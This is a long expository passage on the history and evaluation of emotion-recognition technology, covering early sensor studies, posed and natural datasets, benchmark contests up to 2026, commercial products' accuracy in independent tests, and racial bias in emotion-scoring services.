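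The reference label was therefore the type of road. Healey and Picard had good reason to think it tracked stress, because drivers rated the city as most stressful and rest as least. Two coders who counted events such as stops, turns and changes of gaze in videos of 16 drives found the same order. But a driver in city traffic also moves more. In her thesis, Healey tested how much movement alone could explain, and two features of shoulder tension correctly identified 69% of the segments. That was well below the result with all the sensors but about twice what guessing would give, and a sensor on one shoulder misses most arm and leg movement. The study also had no drive that was exciting without being unpleasant, so it could not separate distress from other kinds of arousal, although the paper defined stress as distress.

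The driving study generalized to new people better than the eight-emotion experiment did. Healey trained the system without the drives of one regular driver, or of the one-time drivers as a group, and then tested it on the drives she had left out. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 97%, provided the system had a resting baseline for each drive.

The researchers also compared the signals with the coders' counts second by second. In Healey's thesis, the correlation between the counts and skin conductance on the hand was between 0.45 and 0.85 in 14 of 16 drives. The exceptions were a drive in which that sensor failed and one in which another car bumped the test car from behind. Healey and Picard suggested modest uses that would still work with a delay of a few minutes, such as sending phone calls to voicemail in heavy traffic. Healey put the recordings online in 2008.

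### Posed faces and acted voices

Studies of faces and voices had more participants, but most also used emotions that people displayed on request. The Cohn-Kanade collection, a standard source for faces from 2000 onward, consists of videos of university students. An experimenter described and demonstrated each of 23 facial displays, which the student then performed, starting from a neutral face.

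Littlewort, Bartlett and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Real-Time Recognition of Facial Expressions*, chose 313 of these videos, from 90 students, because each was labelled with one of the six basic emotions. They used the first frame of each as an example of a neutral face and the last, when the expression was strongest, as an example of the emotion. Their program found the face, shrank it to 48 by 48 pixels and measured edges at many sizes and angles, which produced 165,888 numbers. A learning algorithm selected about 900 useful ones, and support vector machines used these to classify the face as neutral or as showing one of the six emotions. The program was right 93% of the time on students who were not in its training data, compared with 81% to 83% for earlier programs. On a set of Paul Ekman's photographs, it reached 97% after training on others from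 the same set.

Littlewort and colleagues then trained the program on the student videos and tested it on Ekman's photographs. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 60%. Both sets showed posed expressions of the same emotions, so the difference between posed and spontaneous faces cannot explain the drop. The program had evidently learned a good deal about how one laboratory lit, filmed and coached its subjects. Testing on new people had not revealed this because they had been filmed in the same laboratory.

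The best-known collection of acted emotional speech was the Berlin database, which Felix Burkhardt and colleagues published in 2005. Ten actors each spoke ten everyday German sentences in seven ways: neutral, angry, fearful, happy, sad, disgusted and bored. The researchers played about 800 recordings to 20 listeners and favoured recordings that most listeners found natural and whose emotion at least 80% could name, which left about 500. This selection is useful for studying how a clear example of anger sounds, but it makes the database an easy test for a recogniser because it removed the recordings that people found difficult.

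In a 2003 study, Anton Batliner and colleagues used the same acoustic features to analyze speech from actors and from people who believed they were talking to an automatic telephone service. The closer the situation came to real use, the less they could tell about the speaker's emotion from the melody and rhythm of speech. They proposed that such a service should look for signs that the conversation was in trouble instead of particular emotions.

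### Why labels and photographs suited machine learning

The practice of matching faces to a short list of words began in psychology. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* (2026) traces it to experiments that Ekman and his colleagues published in 1969. They went through about 3,000 photographs and selected ones that seemed to show a single emotion. Viewers in several countries then chose one of six words for each face. Ekman took their agreement as evidence that the emotions were universal. Two decades later, the same design gave computer scientists a set of standardised images with one correct answer for each, which supervised learning needs.

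The two groups also had a practical reason to work together. Ekman optimistically estimated in 1992 that coding one minute of facial movement by hand took an hour, after about 100 hours of training. That year he met computer scientists, including the neural-network researcher Terrence Sejnowski, at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation. Their report explained how a neural network could take in the 900 brightness values of a 30-by-30-pixel face, predict a label, and adjust its weights after each error. Campolo notes that this description would still fit many systems today. The researchers lacked a large shared database of labelled faces, which collections such as Cohn-Kanade later supplied.

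Campolo argues that machine learning then led researchers to treat an expression as a signal that a good enough algorithm could extract from noise, and to take a program's success in predicting the labels as a sign that the labels matched real underlying causes. The face experiments show why that inference is unsafe. Littlewort and colleagues used only videos that already had one of six labels, so their experiment could not have shown that some faces fit none of them. Sejnowski's laboratory did begin early to study unposed faces. In *Automatic Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Behavior*, Bartlett, Braathen and colleagues (2001) set out to automate the coding of action units in such faces, which does not require an emotion word.

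### Picard's answers to sceptics

In 2003 Picard replied to six criticisms of the field. Two concerned recognition. One was that most signs of emotion are either beyond the reach of sensors or too alike to tell apart, and the other was that people express emotion too differently for a machine to read them. She compared emotion to weather, in which temperature, humidity and wind vary all the time but people name only certain extreme combinations, such as a blizzard. She expected machines to recognise the emotional equivalents of a blizzard about as well as people do, but not to match human labels for the states in between, because most of those states have no label.

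This was a smaller goal than identifying whatever a person feels, and Picard's group had already changed its research to fit. It was trying to distinguish how people behave when a computer is working well from how they behave when it is annoying them, rather than looking for "joy" or "anger". Either state might be a mixture of emotions. Picard thought a rough measure of frustration could still help a company compare two designs, and that a machine could ask the user when its reading was uncertain.

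Picard also conceded that intelligence might be possible without anything like emotion, after one critic argued that computers need not copy human emotion any more than aeroplanes need to flap their wings. Aaron Sloman had argued something close to this against her earlier claim. She said the hard part of expressing emotion was knowing when to do it, and gave the example of Microsoft's animated paperclip, which looked cheerful just after it had annoyed someone. Critics also objected on ethical grounds that feelings are private and that reading them is always a violation. Picard replied that people constantly notice and try to change each other's moods, often kindly, though she accepted that machines could be put to unscrupulous uses. Her example of noticing a mood was an employee who sees that the boss is shouting, but a shouting boss wants to be noticed, so the example does little to defend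 a sensor that picks up what someone is trying to hide.

### HUMAINE and natural data

European researchers responded to the weakness of acted data mainly by collecting other kinds of data. The European Union funded HUMAINE, a network of research groups that ran from 2004 to 2007 under the psychologist Roddy Cowie at Queen's University Belfast. Its members argued that full-blown episodes of a single emotion are rare, and that a machine in ordinary use would mostly encounter the milder, more mixed feelings in everyday conversation.

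Researchers gathered recordings from television interviews and chat shows, and devised ways to provoke emotion in conversation. In one method, the Sensitive Artificial Listener, an operator played characters such as gloomy Obadiah and angry Spike, using stock phrases meant to draw the other person into the same mood. Raters often traced valence and arousal continuously as they watched, rather than picking one word for a whole clip.

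Observers had to supply the reference labels for the chat-show recordings because the guests had not been assigned emotions to express. Scores on such material were generally lower than on acted speech, partly because the signs of emotion were fainter and partly because the labels were less certain. Later shared tests addressed both problems.

### The interactional objection

Kirsten Boehner, Rogério DePaula, Paul Dourish and Phoebe Sengers thought that better data would not be enough. In *How Emotion Is Made and Measured* (2007), they argued that affective computing treats emotion as a kind of information. On this model, a person has a definite internal state that produces signals, which a computer decodes and passes on without loss. They found this ironic, since the field had set out to correct a view of the mind as a cold processor of information but ended up treating feelings as more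 information to process.

They proposed instead that people make emotions together, in particular situations and cultures. Suppose a colleague answers a question curtly. Whether this was anger may depend on what happens next. The other person may take offence, laugh or ask what is wrong, and the colleague may only then decide that they were angry, tired or joking. If so, the emotion was not yet complete when the colleague answered, so a microphone could not have detected it then, and more recordings and raters would not help.

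Boehner and colleagues therefore proposed a different goal for design, that a system should help people express, interpret and reflect on emotion, and could leave the meaning open. Affector, which Sengers and Boehner helped to develop at Cornell University, linked the offices of two friends by video and distorted the picture in response to simple readings such as movement. The friends could change the rules for the distortion and had to work out for themselves what a blurred or tinted picture showed about the other's day. A Swedish project, eMoto, took a similar approach to text messages. The sender squeezed and moved a stylus to choose a coloured, animated background, and the recipient decided what it meant. Neither system had to name an emotion, so the designers could not score it for accuracy. Instead, they asked users what it had come to mean to them and whether it had become part of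 how they understood each other.

Researchers who build recognisers can accept much of this and keep building them. Skin conductance rose with the demands of the road in most of Healey's drives, whether or not stress is a definite internal state. A designer can stop naming the emotion and predict something checkable, such as whether a driver will miss a turning or a user will abandon a task. Picard's research on frustration had moved in this direction, and her proposal that a computer should show users what it has inferred leaves them free to reject the inference. Open interpretation also cannot replace measurement. If a car diverts calls when its driver seems overloaded, its designers need to know how often it diverts the wrong ones, and they cannot learn that by asking drivers what the system means to them.

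The reply works for systems whose users can correct them or whose predictions can be checked against events. It offers little support for a program used to tell an employer or a police officer that a stranger is angry. Such a program has to treat the emotion as a fact about the person at that moment, and the person may never see the result or get to dispute it.

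## Shared tests and recordings from ordinary life, 2009 onward

Before 2009, speech laboratories could rarely tell whose emotion recogniser was better because they used different recordings, looked for different emotions and split training and test data differently. The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge, which used the recordings of German children and a robot dog, was the first public contest to put speech programs through the same test.

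### The first speech contest

Schuller and colleagues gave entrants 9,959 labelled chunks of speech from one school and 8,257 unlabelled chunks from another, which were in random order and did not identify the child speaking. Entrants could upload their predictions up to 25 times. They could build a whole system, try a new classifier on the organisers' 384 features, or submit new features for the organisers to test. One task used five categories and the other used two, negative and non-negative.

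The organisers' own programs reached an unweighted average recall of 38.2% on five categories and 67.7% on two, where guessing would give 20% and 50%. *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries did only slightly better, at 41.7% and 70.3%. Combining the top entries gave 44.0% and 71.2%. In a separate 2009 comparison, Björn Schuller and others reached about 85% on the seven categories of the Berlin database of acted speech, also with speakers who were not in the training data.

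Acting explains only part of this difference. Most earlier studies of natural speech, including the organisers' own, had left out the unclear cases. When the organisers kept only the children's speech on which most labellers agreed, their programs scored above 65% on four categories. With only the most typical examples, the programs scored close to 80%, and above 90% on two categories. The children were just as spontaneous in those experiments as in the contest. Having four categories instead of five helped a little, but most of the improvement came from selecting the recordings. The contest used everything the children had said because a working product has to handle unclear speech too.

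The recordings contained very little strong emotion. A majority of labellers heard anger in 84 of the 48,401 words and surprise in none. The organisers merged "angry" with "touchy" and "reprimanding" to have enough examples.

### Contests and collections for faces

Researchers who studied faces soon set up contests of their own. FERA, in 2011, used short videos of ten actors performing five emotions. AVEC, which began the same year, used conversations with the characters of the Sensitive Artificial Listener, and entrants had to predict ratings on scales such as valence instead of naming emotions. EmotiW followed in 2013 with clips from feature films, in which faces turn away, move into shadow and share the screen with others. The winner of the first EmotiW contest sorted 41% of clips correctly into seven categories. By 2018 the winning score was about 62%.

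Film clips still show acted emotions, and a few thousand clips is a small number for training a large neural network. Far more material was available on the internet.

| Collection | Material | Possible answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | 35,887 small grey images from Google image search | Six basic emotions and neutral | The search term, checked by people |
| AffectNet (2017) | About 1 million images from web searches, some 440,000 of them labelled by hand | The same seven and contempt; also valence and arousal | One trained annotator for most images |
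| Aff-Wild (2017) | 298 YouTube videos | Valence and arousal | Several annotators, rating continuously as they watched |
| Aff-Wild2 (as used in 2026) | 548 videos for expressions, 594 for valence and arousal | Six basic emotions, neutral and "other"; also valence and arousal | Seven experts for expressions, four for valence and arousal |
| MSP-Podcast | Over 400 hours of podcast speech | Seven emotions, neutral and "other"; also valence, arousal and dominance | At least five online workers per clip |

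These pictures are called "in the wild" because of where they came from, but many of the expressions in them are posed. A search for "angry man" returns stock photographs of models scowling for the camera. A FER2013 label therefore mostly shows which search term returned the picture and whether a person checking it thought the term fitted.

The videos are a better guide to how often people make the basic expressions. In *From Affect to Complex Behavior*, Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2026) count about 1.5 million labelled frames in the expression part of Aff-Wild2. The largest category is "other", at 34%, followed by neutral at 31%. Fear and disgust together make up 3%. A program limited to the six basic emotions and neutral could not correctly label the third of the frames marked "other".

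### How often annotators agree

Two annotators labelled the same 36,000 AffectNet images and chose the same category for 60.7% of them. Ian Goodfellow, one of the contest's organisers, estimated that people matched the official FER2013 label about 65% of the time.

Agreement is lower still for podcast speech. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for MSP-Podcast and 0.48 for the acted conversations of IEMOCAP. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters, and 0 again means agreement no better than chance. The raters did not settle on a single label for 19.4% of the podcast clips and 25% of the IEMOCAP clips. Podcast raters had many ways to differ. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), each picked one main emotion from nine options and could then add others from a list of 17, which included similar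 emotions such as annoyance and frustration.

An invented example shows why disagreement limits what a score can mean. Suppose that 60% of all possible listeners would call a clip angry and 40% would call it neutral. The makers of a dataset ask five listeners and keep the majority's answer. The chance that the majority says "angry" is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

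For clips like this one, a program that always gave the most common human answer would be marked wrong about a third of the time. Two separate panels of five listeners would agree on only 57% of such clips. A difference of a few points between two programs may therefore come from who was on the panel.

A program can still score higher than the rate at which two individuals agree, because it can learn the habits of a whole group of annotators and predict their combined label better than any one person does. The winner of the FER2013 contest scored 71%, above Goodfellow's estimate for people. The program had trained on 28,709 examples of how that collection used its seven emotion labels, so its higher score does not mean it understood faces better than people do.

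Disagreement among labellers also explains only some of programs' errors. On the children's speech, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that programs tended to disagree on the same chunks as the labellers, but the correlation was only 0.33 with two categories and 0.20 with five. Programs therefore disagreed on many chunks that the labellers had found clear.

### Combining face, voice and other signals

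Adding a second signal can compensate for a faint one. *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems* (2015), by Sidney D'Mello and Jacqueline Kory, covered 90 systems that combined at least two signals, most often face and voice. The combination beat the best single signal in 85% of the systems. The average improvement was 9.8% and the median 6.6%.

The improvement from combining signals was 12.7% for systems trained on acted data and 4.6% for those trained on natural data. One likely reason for the difference is that an actor told to be angry shows anger in face, voice and words together, so the signals help confirm one another. In ordinary conversation, someone may complain in a level voice or smile while giving bad news, so the signals may conflict and the program has to determine which one is more reliable.

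Just over half of the 90 multimodal systems used acted expressions, and 62% were person-dependent, meaning they were tested on people whose data had also been used to train them.

### Familiar people and unfamiliar collections

When the same person appears in both training and test data, a program can score well by recognising the person. If one speaker is angry in most of their clips, a program that has learned to identify that voice can label the clips "angry" without detecting any anger. Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The expression part of Aff-Wild2 has 2.6 million frames but only 437 people, and splitting the frames at random would put near-copies in both the training and test data. The organisers of its contests therefore keep each person in only one part of the data.

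FERA measured this effect on faces by testing programs on both actors from the training videos and new ones. The winning program recognised about 96% of familiar actors' emotions and 75% of new actors'. For the organisers' own program, the figures were 73% and 44%. Kim and André had found a similar drop with bodily signals. Some of the advantage is legitimate, because a program trained on videos of someone may have learned how that person shows joy.

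A new collection also brings different cameras, settings and annotators. Training on one collection and testing on another, as Littlewort and colleagues had done with posed faces, is called cross-corpus testing. Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026), in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, give figures that help to separate the causes. They took a network trained to rate valence and arousal from AffectNet photographs and ran it on Aff-Wild2 videos. Its concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) averaged 0.32 over the two scales. The average rose to 0.50 after they trained a single simple layer on Aff-Wild2's labels to convert the network's outputs into ratings for this collection.

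Most of the improvement was in arousal, which rose from 0.23 to 0.54, while valence rose only from 0.41 to 0.47. The network had not changed, so it must already have been detecting much of the necessary information but lacked a way to convert it into arousal as Aff-Wild2's annotators rated it. Without new labels, such a program will probably score closer to the lower figure on new recordings.

Speech collections differ in their labels too. The 2022 study of speech labels found that raters for IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast placed angry speech differently on the valence and arousal scales. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts 12,913 annotators in the training part of one MSP-Podcast release and six in all of IEMOCAP, so a program trained on IEMOCAP learns from the judgments of six people.

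### What deep networks changed

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, describe the field's move from features chosen by engineers to features learned by neural networks. The change came early for faces. The winner of the FER2013 contest was a convolutional network, which learns small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones.

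Pre-training mattered at least as much. Emotion labels are expensive compared with recordings of speech. Networks such as WavLM and HuBERT first learn the general structure of speech by predicting hidden parts of many hours of unlabelled audio, while Whisper learns to transcribe speech. Researchers can then adapt these networks with only a modest number of emotion labels. Whisper's transcripts also let a program consider what people say as well as how they say it.

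To measure progress since the 2009 contest, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 models, representing the main ideas of the intervening years, on the contest's recordings of children's speech and tested them on the original test set. With standard settings, the top scores were 42.8% on five categories and 69.2% on two. They then tried 18 combinations of settings for each of five leading models, which raised the top scores to 45.4% and 71.7%, slightly above those achieved by combining the 2009 entries.

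Even this small gain overstates the newer models' improvement, because the researchers deliberately reported the settings that did best on the test set itself and made 90 tuning runs for each task, whereas each entrant in 2009 had 25 attempts. Across the 43 models, scores had almost no correlation with the year of design.

None of the models received a transcript, so the comparison leaves out one important advance. Several also failed to learn anything at the standard settings, a failure that reflects the settings more than the models. The best model on five categories was a small version of Whisper, and the researchers suspect that its knowledge of German words helped. Still, fifteen years of work on the sound of speech had barely improved the results on these recordings.

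### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Progress has been clearer on podcast speech, where programs can use larger training sets and the words spoken. The 2025 speech contest drew 93 teams, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025). The training set had 84,260 clips from 2,112 speakers, according to *MATER* (2025), a paper by one of the teams. The test set had 400 clips for each of eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.

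Both this contest and the face contest ranked programs on expression categories by F1. For each category, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the program's answers of, say, "fear" that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion category. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, like unweighted average recall, gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

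The winner, described in *MEDUSA* by Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), had a macro-F1 of 0.432 and was right on 43.2% of the clips, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It combined 14 models, each built on two or three pre-trained networks for sound or text. The models learned the whole distribution of raters' votes, such as two for "happy" and one for "neutral", whereas most systems learn only the majority's label. In the team's own experiments, replacing the votes with single labels lowered the component models' F1 by 8% on average, more than any other change they tried.

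*Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best team in a similar contest in 2024 had reached only about 0.35. Their entry, among the leaders in 2025, also trained on clips without an agreed label, which most earlier systems had discarded. These clips made up about 19% of the training data.

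The test set contained no such clips, nor any labelled "other", so the problem Schuller and colleagues raised in 2009 remained. It also had equal numbers of clips in each category, unlike ordinary speech. Fear accounts for less than 2% of the training clips that have one of the eight labels. If the winning system identified 43% of fearful clips and spread its mistakes evenly over the other categories, only about one in twelve of its "fear" answers would be correct in speech with the same mix of emotions as those training clips.

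The main contest for faces is now ABAW (Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild), which uses Aff-Wild2. Kollias and colleagues report the results of the tenth round, held in 2026. The winning team's average CCC for valence and arousal was 0.62, the runner-up's was 0.58, and the organisers' simple network scored 0.20. That team combined facial features, sound, and descriptions of behaviour from Qwen3-VL, a general multimodal model. The best macro-F1 for the eight expression categories was 0.391, the second best was 0.386, and the organisers' was 0.225.

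The runner-up for expressions, the system by Savchenko and Tsypliakova, had scored 0.474 on the validation videos, which entrants use for tuning. It lost almost a fifth of that score on people and videos it had not been tuned for. Validation scores can also rank systems in a different order from the final results. *Leveraging Lightweight Facial Models and Textual Modality in Audio-visual Emotional Understanding in-the-Wild* (Savchenko, 2025) describes the system that won the 2025 expression contest. It had scored 0.446 on the validation videos, below the runner-up's 0.465. The winner of a 2024 round had scored 0.556, so validation scores have not risen steadily. An eleventh round followed later in 2026, and *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026) describes an entry for two of its tasks, predicting several kinds of label at once and recognising ambivalence or hesitancy.

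### How far the gap has closed

The speech tests used different numbers of categories, so the last column of the table makes their results easier to compare by putting each score on a scale from 0% (guessing) to 100% (a perfect result).

| Test | Categories | Best unweighted average recall | Distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted speech, Berlin database, 2009 | 7 | About 85% | 82% |
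| Children and robot dog, best entry in 2009 | 5 | 41.7% | 27% |
| Children and robot dog, best later model tested in 2024 | 5 | 45.4% | 32% |
| Podcast speech, 2025 winner | 8 | 43.2% | 35% |

On this measure, speech programs closed less than a tenth of the gap between the children's speech and the acted speech of 2009. The podcast result is better but comes from different recordings with different labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference is progress. No program should be expected to close the gap completely, because the Berlin database excludes recordings that listeners found difficult, and such speech is common in ordinary life.

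## Commercial emotion software and independent tests of it

Companies were selling finished emotion-recognition software while research groups entered contests. Many newspaper readers first heard of such software in December 2005, when University of Amsterdam researchers ran their program on a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* and announced that she was 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry.

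The program compared a face with the same face at rest. No neutral portrait of the Mona Lisa's sitter was available, so the lead researcher, Nicu Sebe, used a blend of the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry instead. His colleague Harro Stokman told reporters that the group knew the result would be unscientific, according to The Seattle Times' *"Mona Lisa" smile is no mystery, scientists discover* (2005). The software could not register subtle emotions, which is a serious limitation when analyzing the Mona Lisa's smile.

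The four figures add up to 100 because the program divided a fixed total among its categories. They do not give the chance that it was right. Connor (2005) reported in *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'* that Sebe treated them as parts of a mixed expression. But a program that could not distinguish whether a face was happy or disgusted could produce the same numbers.

Daily Research News Online reported that Unilever hired Sebe and Theo Gevers to analyse films of people eating after hearing about the painting. Ice cream and chocolate produced the most "happy" faces, ahead of cereal bars, yogurt and apples. Each volunteer also posed an expression for the computer to compare with the natural one.

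### From laboratories to products

The Dutch company VicarVision presented FaceReader in 2005, and Noldus now sells it. Emotient, a spin-off from the University of California San Diego, developed Facet from CERT, a program by Littlewort and colleagues. Facet left the market after Apple bought Emotient. Affectiva, which Picard co-founded, came out of the MIT Media Laboratory in 2009 with a product called Affdex. In 2015, Microsoft released a cloud service that let programmers send in a picture of a face and get back emotion scores.

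Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues reported in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020) that emotion software had at least 16 suppliers by 2020. They also cited a forecast that the affective computing market would reach $90 billion by 2024. The expected buyers were in security, medicine, education, telecommunications, marketing and the car industry.

According to *Measuring facial mimicry*, Affdex detects action units by comparing a new video with about 27,000 hand-coded videos. It then calculates the probability of each emotion from those action units. Affectiva does not disclose the exact algorithm, so outsiders can judge it only by its results.

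Advertisers and consumer researchers were early users. They usually want an average over many viewers, in which random errors partly cancel out. Employers and security firms, however, need a correct answer about one person. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) describes organisations that had job applicants answer set questions on video and then used software to analyse their faces. Other companies were developing programs to scan crowds for threats, and named doubt and anger as warning signs.

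### The evidence behind vendors' claims

Noldus makes unusually specific claims about accuracy. Its manual for FaceReader 10 gives 98.7% on one collection of photographs, ADFES, and 97.2% on another, WSEFEP. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues repeated both tests and got 98.7% and 96.2% (*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, 2026), so the claims are essentially true.

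However, they are true of very easy pictures. The makers of WSEFEP chose 30 people from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience and how actively they moved their faces. Judges then helped choose photographs that showed a single emotion strongly and clearly. ADFES also contains posed expressions. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Eva Krumhuber and colleagues ran Facet, a rival to FaceReader, on videos from 14 collections. Facet scored 97% on ADFES, which tied for its highest score. It therefore did almost as well as FaceReader on the videos that the ADFES photographs came from.

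Research papers repeat figures like these from manuals. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a 2025 study of how people judge their own expressions, cites the developer's figure of 96% for FaceReader 8.1 as a reason to trust the program. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, also from 2025, instead cites an independent test of Affdex that found 73% accuracy on posed photographs and 55% on video. The study nevertheless used Affdex to measure interviewees' emotions on video.

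### Eight products and fourteen people

Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial products on 937 videos and asked 14 people to judge the same videos. In 467 of them, 78 people posed the six basic emotions. The other 470 showed students reacting to emotional scenes from films and television.

People picked one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion" for each video. The programs scored every frame, and the researchers combined those scores to find the highest-scoring of the six emotions for the whole video. An answer counted as correct if it matched the collection's own label.

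| Product and company | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 72.5% | 71.7–73.2% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 61.9% | 58.8–65.0% |
| FaceReader 7 (VicarVision) | 57.3% | 54.1–60.5% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 56.8% | 53.6–60.0% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55.1% | 51.9–58.3% |
| Cognitive Services: Face (Microsoft) | 52.6% | 49.4–55.8% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50.5% | 47.3–53.7% |
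| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 48.6% | 45.4–51.8% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48.4% | 45.1–51.6% |

People beat every product by at least ten percentage points, even though they had an option that the programs lacked. The order of the products is less certain, because most neighbours in the table have overlapping intervals. MorphCast, whose product came seventh, has put Dupré and colleagues' paper on its website.

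The products also often disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 compared with 0.58 for the human observers. A company that switched suppliers could get noticeably different results from the same recordings.

On videos of posed expressions, the two best products came close to human accuracy. Most products did worse on videos of induced expressions, and their mistakes there were less like people's. Dupré and colleagues suggest that the companies had trained their programs mainly on posed faces.

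The induced set has two weaknesses as a test. It contains 196 happy videos but only 13 fearful and 3 angry ones, so a program that always answered "happy" would be right 42% of the time. The labels were also the judgments of the collection's makers, not the students' reports of what they felt. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) did use self-reports, and found that both people and an automatic classifier were poor at inferring them from spontaneous expressions.

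### When software matches people

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, which Krumhuber also worked on, found no human advantage. In its first experiment, 124 people each judged half of a selection of 162 videos. They were right 65.1% of the time, and Facet was right 65.4% of the time. People and Facet also tended to make the same mistakes, such as taking fear for surprise. With so few videos, Facet's average is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction, so the result does not rule out a modest advantage for either.

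Facet then analysed all 3,812 videos of basic emotions in the 14 collections. It was right on 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the spontaneous ones, with scores for individual collections ranging from 26% to 97%. Facet was more likely to name the right emotion when the face closely matched the textbook combination of action units for that emotion. Tilted heads and movement across the picture made errors more likely.

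*Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* reports a result even more favourable to software, which did better than people on posed expressions and as well as them on spontaneous ones. The abstract appears on the website of iMotions, which has distributed both Facet and Affdex.

An experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues, summarised by Dupré and colleagues, shows most clearly how software depends on textbook expressions. CERT, the forerunner of Facet, recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%. A product could therefore match people on a collection of strong expressions and still do far worse than they do in an ordinary conversation.

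### Film stills

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) compared FaceReader 8 with two cloud services, Microsoft's Azure Face and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. The comparison used 1,246 posed photographs and 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. The film stills varied in lighting and camera angle, and viewers rated the expressions in them as much more genuine, although the film actors were performing too.

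FaceReader was the most accurate on the posed photographs at 97%, followed by Azure at 81% and Face++ at 79%. On the film stills, Azure was the most accurate at 57%, followed by Face++ at 32% and FaceReader at 31%.

Those figures leave out faces for which a product gave no usable result. Following advice for FaceReader users, the researchers discarded images that FaceReader had rated as low quality, which removed 74% of the film stills. Azure failed to find a face in 20%, and Face++ in fewer than 1%. If a missing result counts as a failure, Azure was right on about 45% of all the stills, Face++ on 32% and FaceReader on 8%. When a person's job is at stake, no result is better than a guess, but a buyer needs to know how often a product will fail to give one.

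Azure performed about as well overall on the stills as the 101 human raters. But people were better than all three products at recognising anger and fear, the emotions that matter most in a system meant to detect threats. Azure identified 38% of the angry faces and 3% of the fearful faces it processed, Face++ 15% and 18%, and FaceReader 14% and 0%.

### Do the old results still hold?

The 2020 ranking is of little use to a buyer in 2026. Facet is no longer available, Microsoft has retired its emotion feature, and neither Küntzler and colleagues nor Salas-Cáceres and colleagues retested all eight products. Even in 2021, the product that performed best of three on posed photographs performed worst on film stills.

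FaceReader is the easiest product to follow over time. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tested version 10 on two collections of short videos, RAVDESS and CREMA-D, in which actors speak set sentences with different emotions. Talking changes the shape of the mouth, and the actors' expressions are less intense than those in the photographs.

| Version | Material | Accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Posed and induced videos | 57% | Dupré and colleagues |
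| 8 | Posed photographs | 97% | Küntzler and colleagues |
| 8 | Film stills, after discarding 74% | 31% | Küntzler and colleagues |
| 10 | Posed photographs, ADFES | 99% | Salas-Cáceres and colleagues |
| 10 | Posed photographs, WSEFEP | 96% | Salas-Cáceres and colleagues |
| 10 | Acted speech, RAVDESS | 37% | Salas-Cáceres and colleagues |
| 10 | Acted speech, CREMA-D | 15% | Salas-Cáceres and colleagues |

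The material changed from test to test, so the table cannot show exactly how much FaceReader has improved. It does show that the software still scores high on posed photographs but low in other tests.

FaceReader's score on CREMA-D, which is about what guessing would give, may be too low. The program mostly failed to recognise happiness there, although it had done so fairly well on RAVDESS and every other program in the study did so fairly well on CREMA-D. The researchers had joined the clips into one long video for FaceReader, so a timing error could have assigned its answers to the wrong clips. FaceReader is unlikely to have failed to find the faces, since even a simple, much older face detector missed only about 0.2% of them.

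One obvious remedy is to train on larger and more natural collections, and the same study gives some idea of how much this helps. The researchers tested two versions of DAN, an academic neural network, one trained on AffectNet and the other on a different collection, RAF-DB. The AffectNet version correctly labelled 60.5% of the RAVDESS clips and 48.7% of the CREMA-D clips, about ten points more than the RAF-DB version on each set, and it beat FaceReader on both. Better training data clearly helps, but the AffectNet version still mislabelled about half of the CREMA-D clips.

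### Basketball players and racial bias

Average accuracy can hide errors that affect some people more than others. In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two emotion-recognition services for such errors, using 400 official portraits of National Basketball Association (NBA) players. The players were all men of similar age and athleticism, wore similar clothes and looked at the camera.

In The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reported that Face++ rated black players twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated black players three times as contemptuous. When she compared players with similar smiles, Face++ still gave black players higher anger scores, however much they smiled. Microsoft's service gave black players higher contempt scores when expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

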